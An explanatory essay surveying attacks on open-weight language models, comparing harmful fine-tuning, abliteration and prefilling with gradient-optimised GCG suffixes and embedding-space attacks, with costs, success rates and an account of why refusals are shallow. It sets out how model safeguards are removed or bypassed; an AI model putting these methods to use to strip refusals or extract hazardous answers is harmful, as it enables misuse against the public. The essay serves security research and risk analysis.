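# Fine-tuning and refusal removal versus adversarial prompts as attacks on open-weight language models

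## What holding a model's weights lets an attacker do

A large language model is a program that continues text. It turns input into output using its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on a private or rented computer, and alter it. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that "open source" is usually the wrong name for them because their developers release the weights without the training code or the data.

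Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the most capable had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* page puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Developers also cannot recall weights once they have published them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot roll back gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

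A model learns most of what it knows, including dangerous knowledge, from the large and varied text used in pretraining. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the two usual methods. The developer can train the model to imitate refusals, or can give it a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request and adjust the weights until the refusal is more likely. Neither method deletes the knowledge. In *Do Not Write Jailbreak Papers*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, the security researcher Javier Rando treats refusal as a security feature added to models that still have hazardous knowledge and can use it. So, as Kuo and colleagues note, harmful fine-tuning (further training on examples of compliance) often serves to remove the refusals rather than to add a capability.

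Companies that host models add filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers, but a person who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both call disabling these filters trivial. Unless the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data, the only remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse.

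### Where an attacker can intervene

To produce an answer, the software splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to turn the vectors it receives into new ones, called activations. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and repeats the process. An attacker can intervene at the input, the activations or the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks that modify activations or weights "model tampering" and contrasts them with attacks that only choose the input.

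Most input attacks are prompts that people write by hand, such as a harmful request inside a piece of fiction. An input-level gradient attack automates the search for a prompt that works. The attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. The best-known such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to decide which tokens to swap. The result is still text, so anyone can paste it into any chat window. Prefilling is a cruder attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, in a tone of agreement, and the model continues from there.

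An embedding-space attack falls between changing a model's input and changing its activations. It optimises the vectors that represent tokens without converting them back into words. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that these vectors can't be used against a hosted service, which accepts only text, and that they don't transfer directly to another model, because its vectors have different meanings. Che and colleagues classify these attacks as tampering.

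An attack on activations changes the model's internal state during a run and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes an attacker who watches that state and overwrites selected parts of it before the next layer computes. The attacker needs control of the running program, but no training data and little computing power. Abliteration removes a direction in the activations that separates refused requests from answered ones. An attacker can do this during each run or build the same change into the weights. A change to the weights is lasting, so the attacker can make it once, save the file, and give it to other people.

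| Attack | What changes | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | Input text | Send text to the model |
| Input-level gradient attack | Input text | Read the weights of the target, or of a model similar enough for the prompt to carry over; send text |
| Prefilling | Opening of the answer | Control the whole text that the model continues |
| Embedding-space attack | Vectors in place of words | Read the weights and control the running program |
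| Activation attack | Intermediate results | Control the running program |
| Harmful fine-tuning, permanent abliteration | Weights | Rewrite the weights of the copy under attack |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without downloading its weights, through a paid service where the company can inspect the training examples. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can destroy a model's safeguards whether the attacker uses such a service or downloaded weights.

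### Reading the weights and changing the copy under attack

Researchers use the term "white-box access" for the ability to read a model's weights and activations. Someone with this access cannot necessarily change the model. Suppose a bank runs its customer assistant on a Qwen model. An attacker can download the same model, read every weight and compute every gradient, but changing the downloaded copy does not alter the one on the bank's server. Fine-tuning therefore does not help the attacker, although a prompt found using the downloaded copy might work on the bank's assistant.

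An attacker who wants a fake news article or a piece of malicious software, and does not care which copy of the model writes it, can attack their own copy. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker can spread hazardous knowledge, produce misinformation and run fake social media accounts without using a model hosted by someone else.

Papers on language model security use "white-box" both for attackers who can only read a model's weights and for attackers who can change them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which tests defences that monitor a model's activations for signs of an attack, gives its attacker the weights, activations and gradients but states that the attacker cannot modify the weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, lets white-box attackers optimise prompts against the target but does not assume that they can fine-tune it or prefill its answers.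 In Hossain, Kowal and colleagues' *TAMPERBENCH* (2026), a test suite for tampering, the attacker may modify the model in any way. Results from the first two settings therefore provide very little evidence about the third.

The restriction that attackers may not change a model's weights comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misjudge them. These attacks typically targeted image classifiers and changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, recall that the strongest attackers in that field could read the weights but not change them. Allowing changes would have made the problem pointless, since an attacker who can retrain a classifier can just train it to be wrong. An attacker of a language model, however, wants a useful output,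 such as a working set of instructions, and it is just as useful if the weights were altered before the model wrote it. Rando and colleagues observe that threat models, the assumptions about what an attacker can do, have loosened accordingly and now allow attackers to fine-tune the model or prune it, which means deleting selected weights.

Developers have been slow to test for tampering with the weights. Che and colleagues found no report that Meta's adversarial testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release had included tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), tests that only vary the input give a lower bound on what people could extract from the weights.

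### How to tell whether an attack worked

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under the attack. A judge, normally another language model, decides which answers count. Rates from different papers often can't be compared directly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison on Llama 2 13B in which GCG scored 31 per cent and a rival method 89. The rival drew 392 answers to each request and kept the best one, while GCG got a single answer. If a request succeeds one time in a hundred, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling and no attack, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once.

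The same problem affects attacks that change the model. Kuo and colleagues report that abliteration succeeded on 73 per cent of one set of requests against a Llama model that they had hardened against fine-tuning. That figure counts a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. A variant picked at random succeeded on 4 per cent of the requests, and one picked after a trial on other requests succeeded on 58 per cent.

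Judges add errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, yet the measured rates come out at 60 and 46. They suspect that attacks with garbled, non-linguistic suffixes provoke more nonsense answers, and that judges wrongly score some of these as successes. That would flatter GCG in a comparison with fine-tuning. Their analysis covers attacks through prompting only, and they say that attacks on the weights need a different setup.

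A high success rate can also come from a model too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the fine-tuning settings that gave the most harmful-looking answers, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59 to 18 per cent. They therefore counted tampering as successful only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, similarly measures accuracy and writing quality alongside compliance.

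An attacker may not need all this. Rando and colleagues point out that the model can lose its general abilities as long as it still produces the harmful information, and Hossain and colleagues concede that their condition may not apply to every attack. The model has to keep only the abilities that the harmful task requires. Writing an abusive message requires very little, while helping with a difficult piece of software probably requires most of what the model can do.

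### The argument against white-box prompts

Blue41 writes on a KU Leuven site about jailbreaking that adversarial prompts need constant adaptation, whereas changing the model is "a one-time effort with enduring results". The argument has four steps.

1. The attacker holds a copy of the model and can change it.
2. Changing the copy costs less than searching for prompts, and it works better.
3. So nobody who holds a copy searches for prompts.
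4. So white-box prompting has no realistic use.

The first step is true for an attacker who wants a fake article, but not for one who is targeting the bank's assistant.

Step 2 is an empirical question. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed fewer passes through the model than the leading input attacks. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although they are unsure how hard it is to get the training data. The answer could change if developers learned to build safeguards that survive modification, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the ones available so far typically fail.

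Step 3 is a prediction about people rather than a deduction, because it assumes that attackers know their options and pick the easiest one that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards (though they can download a copy that somebody else has already changed). The step also treats the two approaches as alternatives, but an attacker with a private copy can use both. When Kuo and colleagues tried this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, prefilling alone succeeded on 37 per cent of requests, abliteration alone on 59 per cent, and the two together on 89 per cent. This shows that the input can still matter after the model has been changed. It isn't evidence that people who change a model go on to run GCG, because the prefill was a fixed phrase that involved no gradient search.

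The last step follows from the third only if a prompt is useless outside the copy on which the attacker found it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, citing earlier findings that successful white-box attacks can transfer to other models, including some unrelated ones. How often this happens with current models, and whether it is worth an attacker's effort, are again empirical questions.

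People who make this argument sometimes call fine-tuning and refusal removal the "dominant" attacks, a word with two meanings. In the game theory sense, the claim is that changing the model works at least as well as adversarial prompts in every situation where the attacker holds the weights, and better in some. One realistic exception would refute it. Rando and colleagues say that an attacker who can change both the input and the model is strictly more powerful than one who can change only the input. This is true because the first attacker has more options, but it doesn't show which option is best in a given case.

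If "dominant" means most used, then showing that fine-tuning and refusal removal are the dominant attacks on open-weight models requires counting attacks, and a few exceptions wouldn't refute the claim. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This is strong evidence that the practice is common, but it is a count of published models, not attacks. Other researchers take the claim as a premise. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), for instance, assumes that bad actors will probably have open-weight models without guardrails. Attackers may also try other methods before fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues expect them to start with abliteration and prefilling, because neither requires training, and prefilling leaves the weights unchanged.

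## How gradient-optimised prompts work and what they cost

An attacker using GCG adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of an unchanged harmful request. Finding a suffix that makes the model comply takes a lot of computation, mainly because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts.

### What the search optimises

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which optimises a suffix to raise the probability that the model's answer opens with a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it. Developers pretrain models to write coherent continuations, so a model that has started by agreeing usually goes on to answer. GCG does not optimise for a complete harmful answer because any request has many acceptable answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be useless for other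 requests. The target sentence repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise produce agreement by changing the subject to something harmless.

In the notation of *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

L(s) = −Σ log p(yₘ | q, s, y₁ … yₘ₋₁),

where q is the request, s the suffix, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired opening. Each term is the model's probability for the next token of that opening, given everything before it. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, L is about 23. At 0.9 each, L is about 1, and the model will produce the whole opening roughly one time in three.

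An attacker can optimise an image by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers L, recalculating the gradient, and repeating. This doesn't work for tokens, which are discrete and can't be changed slightly. Trying every suffix is also impossible, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make guesses. The software can represent a token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a single 1. The gradient of L with respect to that list gives a number gᵢ(v) for each token v at each position i of the suffix. Replacing token a with token b at that position should then change L by about

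gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a).

This estimate is good for tiny changes, but swapping a token is a large one, so the prediction is often wrong. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, call the gradient "a rather weak signal" and give this as the reason why GCG has to test its guesses. The loop runs as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current suffix and list the most promising swaps at each position.
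2. Draw a random sample of those swaps.
3. Run the model once on each resulting suffix to find its true L.
4. Keep the best suffix and start again.

### Where the computation goes

The test runs in the third step are by far the dominant computation, according to Zou and colleagues. A gradient takes about as much computation as three test runs, and each round tests hundreds of candidates, so the gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total. A full search in their experiments tested 256,000 candidates to produce one suffix.

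*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one round of GCG on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, as many as writing 87 answers of 256 tokens each. The 500 rounds that Zou and colleagues ran would take as many operations as writing about 43,000 such answers. A data-centre GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need just under half an hour. This fits the range of 20 minutes to several hours per prompt that *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) gives for earlier optimisation methods.

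Renting the computing for this probably costs a dollar or two for a model of this size. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, and an attacker who tunes a suffix to each request pays it every time, whether or not the suffix works.

Hayase and colleagues showed that the attack can work without the target's gradient. In one version, they took the shortlist from a different model. In a second, they used no gradients and swapped tokens at random. The second version needs more test runs, which they partly offset by first finding the position in the suffix where a swap helps most and concentrating on it. Someone who can read the probabilities that a model assigns to text can therefore run a similar search without having its weights.

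### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix works on many requests. To find one, Zou and colleagues added up the gradients from several requests and kept the swap with the lowest total L. They started with one request and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, up to 25. They had to test each candidate on every active request, so a round could take up to 25 times as much compute as with a single request.

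| Share of requests answered (per cent) | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each request | 99 | 56 |
| One universal suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 100 | 88 |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98 | 84 |

Vicuna is an early chatbot that other researchers built from Meta's first Llama model. On Llama 2, which was much harder to attack, the universal suffix worked better than suffixes optimised for individual requests. Optimising a suffix on 25 requests may make it less likely to overfit to any one of them.

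Universal suffixes weaken Blue41's objection that prompts need constant adaptation. The objection holds for attacks on a hosted service, whose owner can block a prompt once it becomes known. But nobody else can patch a copy on the attacker's own computer, so a universal suffix for that copy keeps working without further optimisation. The remaining drawback is that the suffix fails on some requests (16 per cent of the new ones in this experiment).

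### From a conjecture to automated attack design

A month before GCG appeared, it was unclear whether such attacks could work on chatbots. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing search methods by letting them insert 30 tokens into a conversation to make a model produce abusive words. The better method succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, but at most 8 per cent on Vicuna.

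Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks had failed on Vicuna because the model was robust or because the attacks were poor. They built tests with known solutions by using brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a rare output, then checked whether the attacks could find any input with the same effect. The better attack passed 11 per cent of the tests, and still only 31 per cent with ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks usually missed solutions known to exist, their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that the model was safe.

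Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept images, where an attacker can use the gradient to adjust each pixel, and succeeded every time. These chatbots convert images into the same kind of vectors that represent words, so the experiment showed that some vectors make the models misbehave. They conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect.

GCG was that better search, and it was built from existing techniques. It closely resembles AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in the suffix each round and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests them at all positions. With the same number of test runs, AutoPrompt's universal suffix worked on 35 per cent of new requests to Llama 2, while GCG's worked on 84 per cent. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes made on small open models worked on some closed ones, which is largely why the paper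 became famous.

More than 30 related methods now exist. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports that I-GCG, a successor to GCG, reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent on several models. *Claudini* (2026) gave 33 methods the same amount of computing and the same artificial task of forcing a model to output ten random tokens. The original GCG came about eighth. Methods that use no gradients did badly, but the test had removed components that some of them rely on, such as a judge that scores how harmful an answer is. The ranking therefore measures raw search ability, and a method that ranked low could still be good at extracting harmful answers.

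In *Claudini*, AI agents then designed better attacks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the earlier methods and let it write new ones, test them and try again. It mostly recombined and retuned known ideas. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best new method got it to pass 80 per cent of harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, against 48 per cent for the best earlier method. The other target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. The new methods succeeded against it every time, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

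This makes it hard to argue that gradient attacks are a technical dead end. An agent can now do much of the work that used to take a specialist. But an attacker would normally target both models inside someone else's system, where they serve as a filter or as an assistant that reads untrusted documents. An attacker with a private copy can switch the filter off. *Claudini* describes the potential for high-risk misuse as limited, because its methods need the target's gradients and aren't dramatically stronger than existing ones.

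### Gradients against people and other models

Researchers disagree about how gradient search compares with other ways of writing prompts. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which proposes another successor to GCG, states that optimisation achieves higher success rates than prompts written by experts or by language models. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) states that a method in which one model writes and prunes a tree of prompts achieves success rates comparable to GCG's with far fewer queries. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that the latest models resist GCG suffixes better than older ones did, but that people still succeed by working towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

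These are short remarks in surveys of related work, so they are weak evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Nasr and Carlini had worked on both of the 2023 papers, so they had no obvious reason to understate how well gradient attacks work. Their team attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each from four approaches: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes to the prompt, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the team achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

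Gradient attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time against a defence that adds a protective text to the prompt, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Even so, Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three approaches. They describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive, in need of extensive tuning, and routinely worse than expert humans. On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the model-guided search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the humans because it counts a success by any one of hundreds of people as a success for the group.

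Gradient search probably works well on an undefended open-weight model, where the attacker can run it for as long as they like, while human attackers probably cope better with unfamiliar defences. An attacker with a private copy is in the first situation, where the main alternative to GCG is prefilling, which requires no skill. GCG runs hundreds of thousands of tests to make the model begin its response by agreeing, whereas an attacker who controls the software can write that beginning themselves.

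In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) compared prefilling with GCG on the same requests. They tried three simple variants of the prefilled opening and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Prefilling succeeded on 99 per cent of requests with Qwen3-8B, 90 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B and 22 per cent with Gemma 7B, up to 82 percentage points above GCG with a separate suffix for each request. The gap is inflated because prefilling had three tries and the GCG results come from their own reproduction of the original method, which later versions have surpassed. But prefilling needs no gradients and very little computing, so GCG would be worth running only if it succeeded much more often, and prefilling's rates on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B leave almost no room for that.

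Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also used gradients to optimise a prefill, which is text placed inside the model's answer instead of the user's message. A single prefill for all requests beat their universal GCG suffix by up to 64 points on Llama 3.1 8B, although part of the gain came from different wording of the agreement. Gradients probably help most on a model like Gemma 7B, where a simple prefill usually fails.

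### Optimising vectors in place of words

An embedding-space attack avoids the difficulty with discrete tokens. The attacker adds a few extra vectors to those that represent the request and adjusts their numbers directly:

e ← e − α · sign(∇L),

where e stands for the extra vectors, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to them, and α is the size of the step. Every number moves by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers L. All the vectors change at once, and there are no candidates to test. Nor does the attacker have to keep the changes small, as with an image that must look normal to a person.

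Schwinn and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B in 2023. They triggered an agreeing answer to every request in Zou and colleagues' set, using an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG had a 56 per cent success rate on the same model with individual suffixes. In some cases the model then began repeating the same harmful phrase, so a triggered answer was not always useful.

A follow-up paper, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), estimates that individual attacks of this kind are about 10,000 times faster than comparable attacks on text. To compare this kind of attack directly with fine-tuning, the researchers optimised one universal set of vectors on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with a memory-saving method on a public collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

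| Method | Iterations | Success on the held-out requests (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 88.8 |
| Universal embedding attack | 30 | 88.8 |
| Universal embedding attack | 90 | 93.6 |

The embedding attack also used significantly less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers, only the requests and the opening words of replies that agree to them. On this evidence, fine-tuning isn't better in every respect.

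The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one model and one fine-tuning recipe, with no result for fine-tuning beyond 50 iterations. An answer counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so nonsense could pass, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The researchers measured how predictable the text was and found that the attack made it more so, which suggests the answers were not gibberish, though repetitive text is predictable too. A separate classifier rated the answers under attack as more toxic than those of the fine-tuned model.

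Even if the result holds generally, it may not change what attackers do. Both methods take so little compute that a difference of 20 iterations hardly matters. A fine-tuned model also runs in ordinary chat software, so people with no technical skill can use it, while optimised vectors need software that accepts vectors as input.

Embedding attacks can also recover knowledge that developers have tried to delete. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5 per cent of their quiz questions correctly and the altered one 3.6 per cent. The best attack produced the correct answer at least once for 30.9 per cent of the questions. Asking each question 100 times with random sampling and no attack did so for 27.8 per cent, so most of that knowledge could be recovered without gradients.

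None of this helps the case for GCG, because someone who can run an embedding-space attack can usually also prefill answers, edit activations or retrain the model. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their work on adversarial prompts that full access to a model also allows optimised vectors or fine-tuning. They restrict themselves to text so that their attacks can also be used on models the attacker doesn't have full access to.

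## Why a little fine-tuning removes refusals

GCG takes a lot of compute because tokens are discrete. Weights are continuous, so an attacker can fine-tune the model by adjusting all of them at once in the direction the gradient indicates. Researchers have found since 2023 that a few minutes of fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

### What the training changes

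Fine-tuning continues the training that produced the model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the answer that the trainer wants. The software calculates how probable the model makes each token of that answer, then adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. In symbols, it minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ),

where x is the request, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, and θ stands for the weights. GCG minimises almost the same quantity, but it holds the weights fixed and searches for a suffix. Fine-tuning holds the text fixed and repeats the step

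θ ← θ − η∇L,

where η sets how far the weights move. Companies use the same procedure to adapt a model to customer service or legal work. Only the examples make it harmful.

Training every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the software must store extra numbers for each weight that it changes. For GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, this came to 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut that to 350 gigabytes with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The weights of a layer form large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with

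W = W₀ + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, so that their product has the same shape as W₀. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank. A square matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. At a rank of 4, B and A have 98,304 numbers between them. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before, and training then changes only A and B.

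A product of two such thin matrices can represent only fairly simple changes to W₀. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task requires only simple changes, and their experiments supported this because a rank of one or two was sometimes enough.

The trainer can add BA to the original weights and save a complete new model, or save A and B alone as a small file called an adapter. For GPT-3, the adapter took up 35 megabytes and the full model 350 gigabytes. An adapter is useless without the model it was made for, but anyone who has that model can add the adapter to it.

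People often combine LoRA with quantisation, which stores the fixed weights at lower precision. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) estimate that training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory with 8 bits per weight, and 35 or more with 4 bits. At either precision, the training fits on a single data-centre GPU.

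### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They then tested each model on 330 new requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

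| Answers with the top harmfulness score (per cent) | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |

Training on ten examples cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe. Ten examples can't have taught Llama 2 how to do harmful things in 11 areas, so it must already have been able to produce harmful answers.

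Qi and colleagues also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the top harmfulness score rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. People who only want a more useful model can therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing.

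Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed that the method worked on a model ten times larger, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then the most capable open-weight model. They used LoRA with one GPU and a budget of under $200, including generating the training data. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and by having a person read every answer, and reported the higher count. Adding 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data, raised the refusal rate only to 1.9 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 62 to 63 per cent.

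The cost then fell quickly. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safeguards of Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one rented GPU, for under $0.50, and those of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes, for under $2.50. Removing the smaller model's safeguards on a free cloud service took half an hour. The resulting adapter was under 100 megabytes. Most of the savings came from better software, since Volkov still trained on thousands of examples. These examples came from earlier work by the same organisation, Palisade Research, and the prices exclude the cost of making them. An attacker without a dataset would have to find or write one, although the results with ten examples suggest that it could be very small.

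Volkov reported little loss on standard multiple-choice tests but judged the quality of the harmful answers only by eye. So in 2023 and 2024, researchers had good evidence that cheap fine-tuning removed refusals, but weaker evidence that the resulting answers were of good quality.

### Why refusals go first

When Qi and colleagues first saw fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals, they suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training as it learned something new, but forgetting alone doesn't explain why refusals disappear within a few steps while general knowledge survives. A second paper led by Qi offered a more specific explanation.

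Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They first tested models that had received no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of harmful requests, but the rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers began its answer with a short apology and refusal. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85 to 1 per cent. Refusals are a familiar kind of text, and any model trained on enough of the internet can continue one. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model little more than how to begin a refusal.

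To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they gave harmful answers to models with and without it and compared the predictions for each successive token. Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the probability from the untrained one, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, both models continued it in similar ways.

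The usual training methods make this outcome likely. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making the first token very improbable makes the whole answer improbable, even if every later token remains likely. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start by helping and then stop halfway. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers that the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the later tokens of a harmful answer, so the training stops correcting them.

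This helps explain the speed of harmful fine-tuning. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.0001 and a typical later word 0.5. The first word then adds about 9.2 to L and the later word about 0.7. Training changes the model's predictions most where the errors are largest, which here is in the opening words, where the safeguard also is. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were much larger for the first tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent after two steps, 76 after four and 88 after six.

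They also tested the explanation by changing the training objective to penalise large changes to the first five tokens and leave the later ones almost free. Training Llama 2 on the same harmful examples then produced an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent under the ordinary objective. This is probably their best evidence, because the correlation between early tokens and lost refusals could have had another cause. The new objective helps only a company that controls the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

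### Problems with the explanation

To test whether deeper safety training would make refusals hard to remove, Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Prefilling the answer with 40 harmful tokens succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the original model and 4.5 per cent of the time on the new one. GCG's success rate on one test set fell from 66 to 19 per cent. Harmful fine-tuning still worked, although less well in several cases. Shallowness seems to explain why prefilling works and why fine-tuning is so fast, but further training can change deeper refusals too, because they are also stored in the model's weights.

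Safety training doesn't have to be shallow, either. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a common training method with one that presents the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer. Models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better, but that doesn't establish that they would resist fine-tuning.

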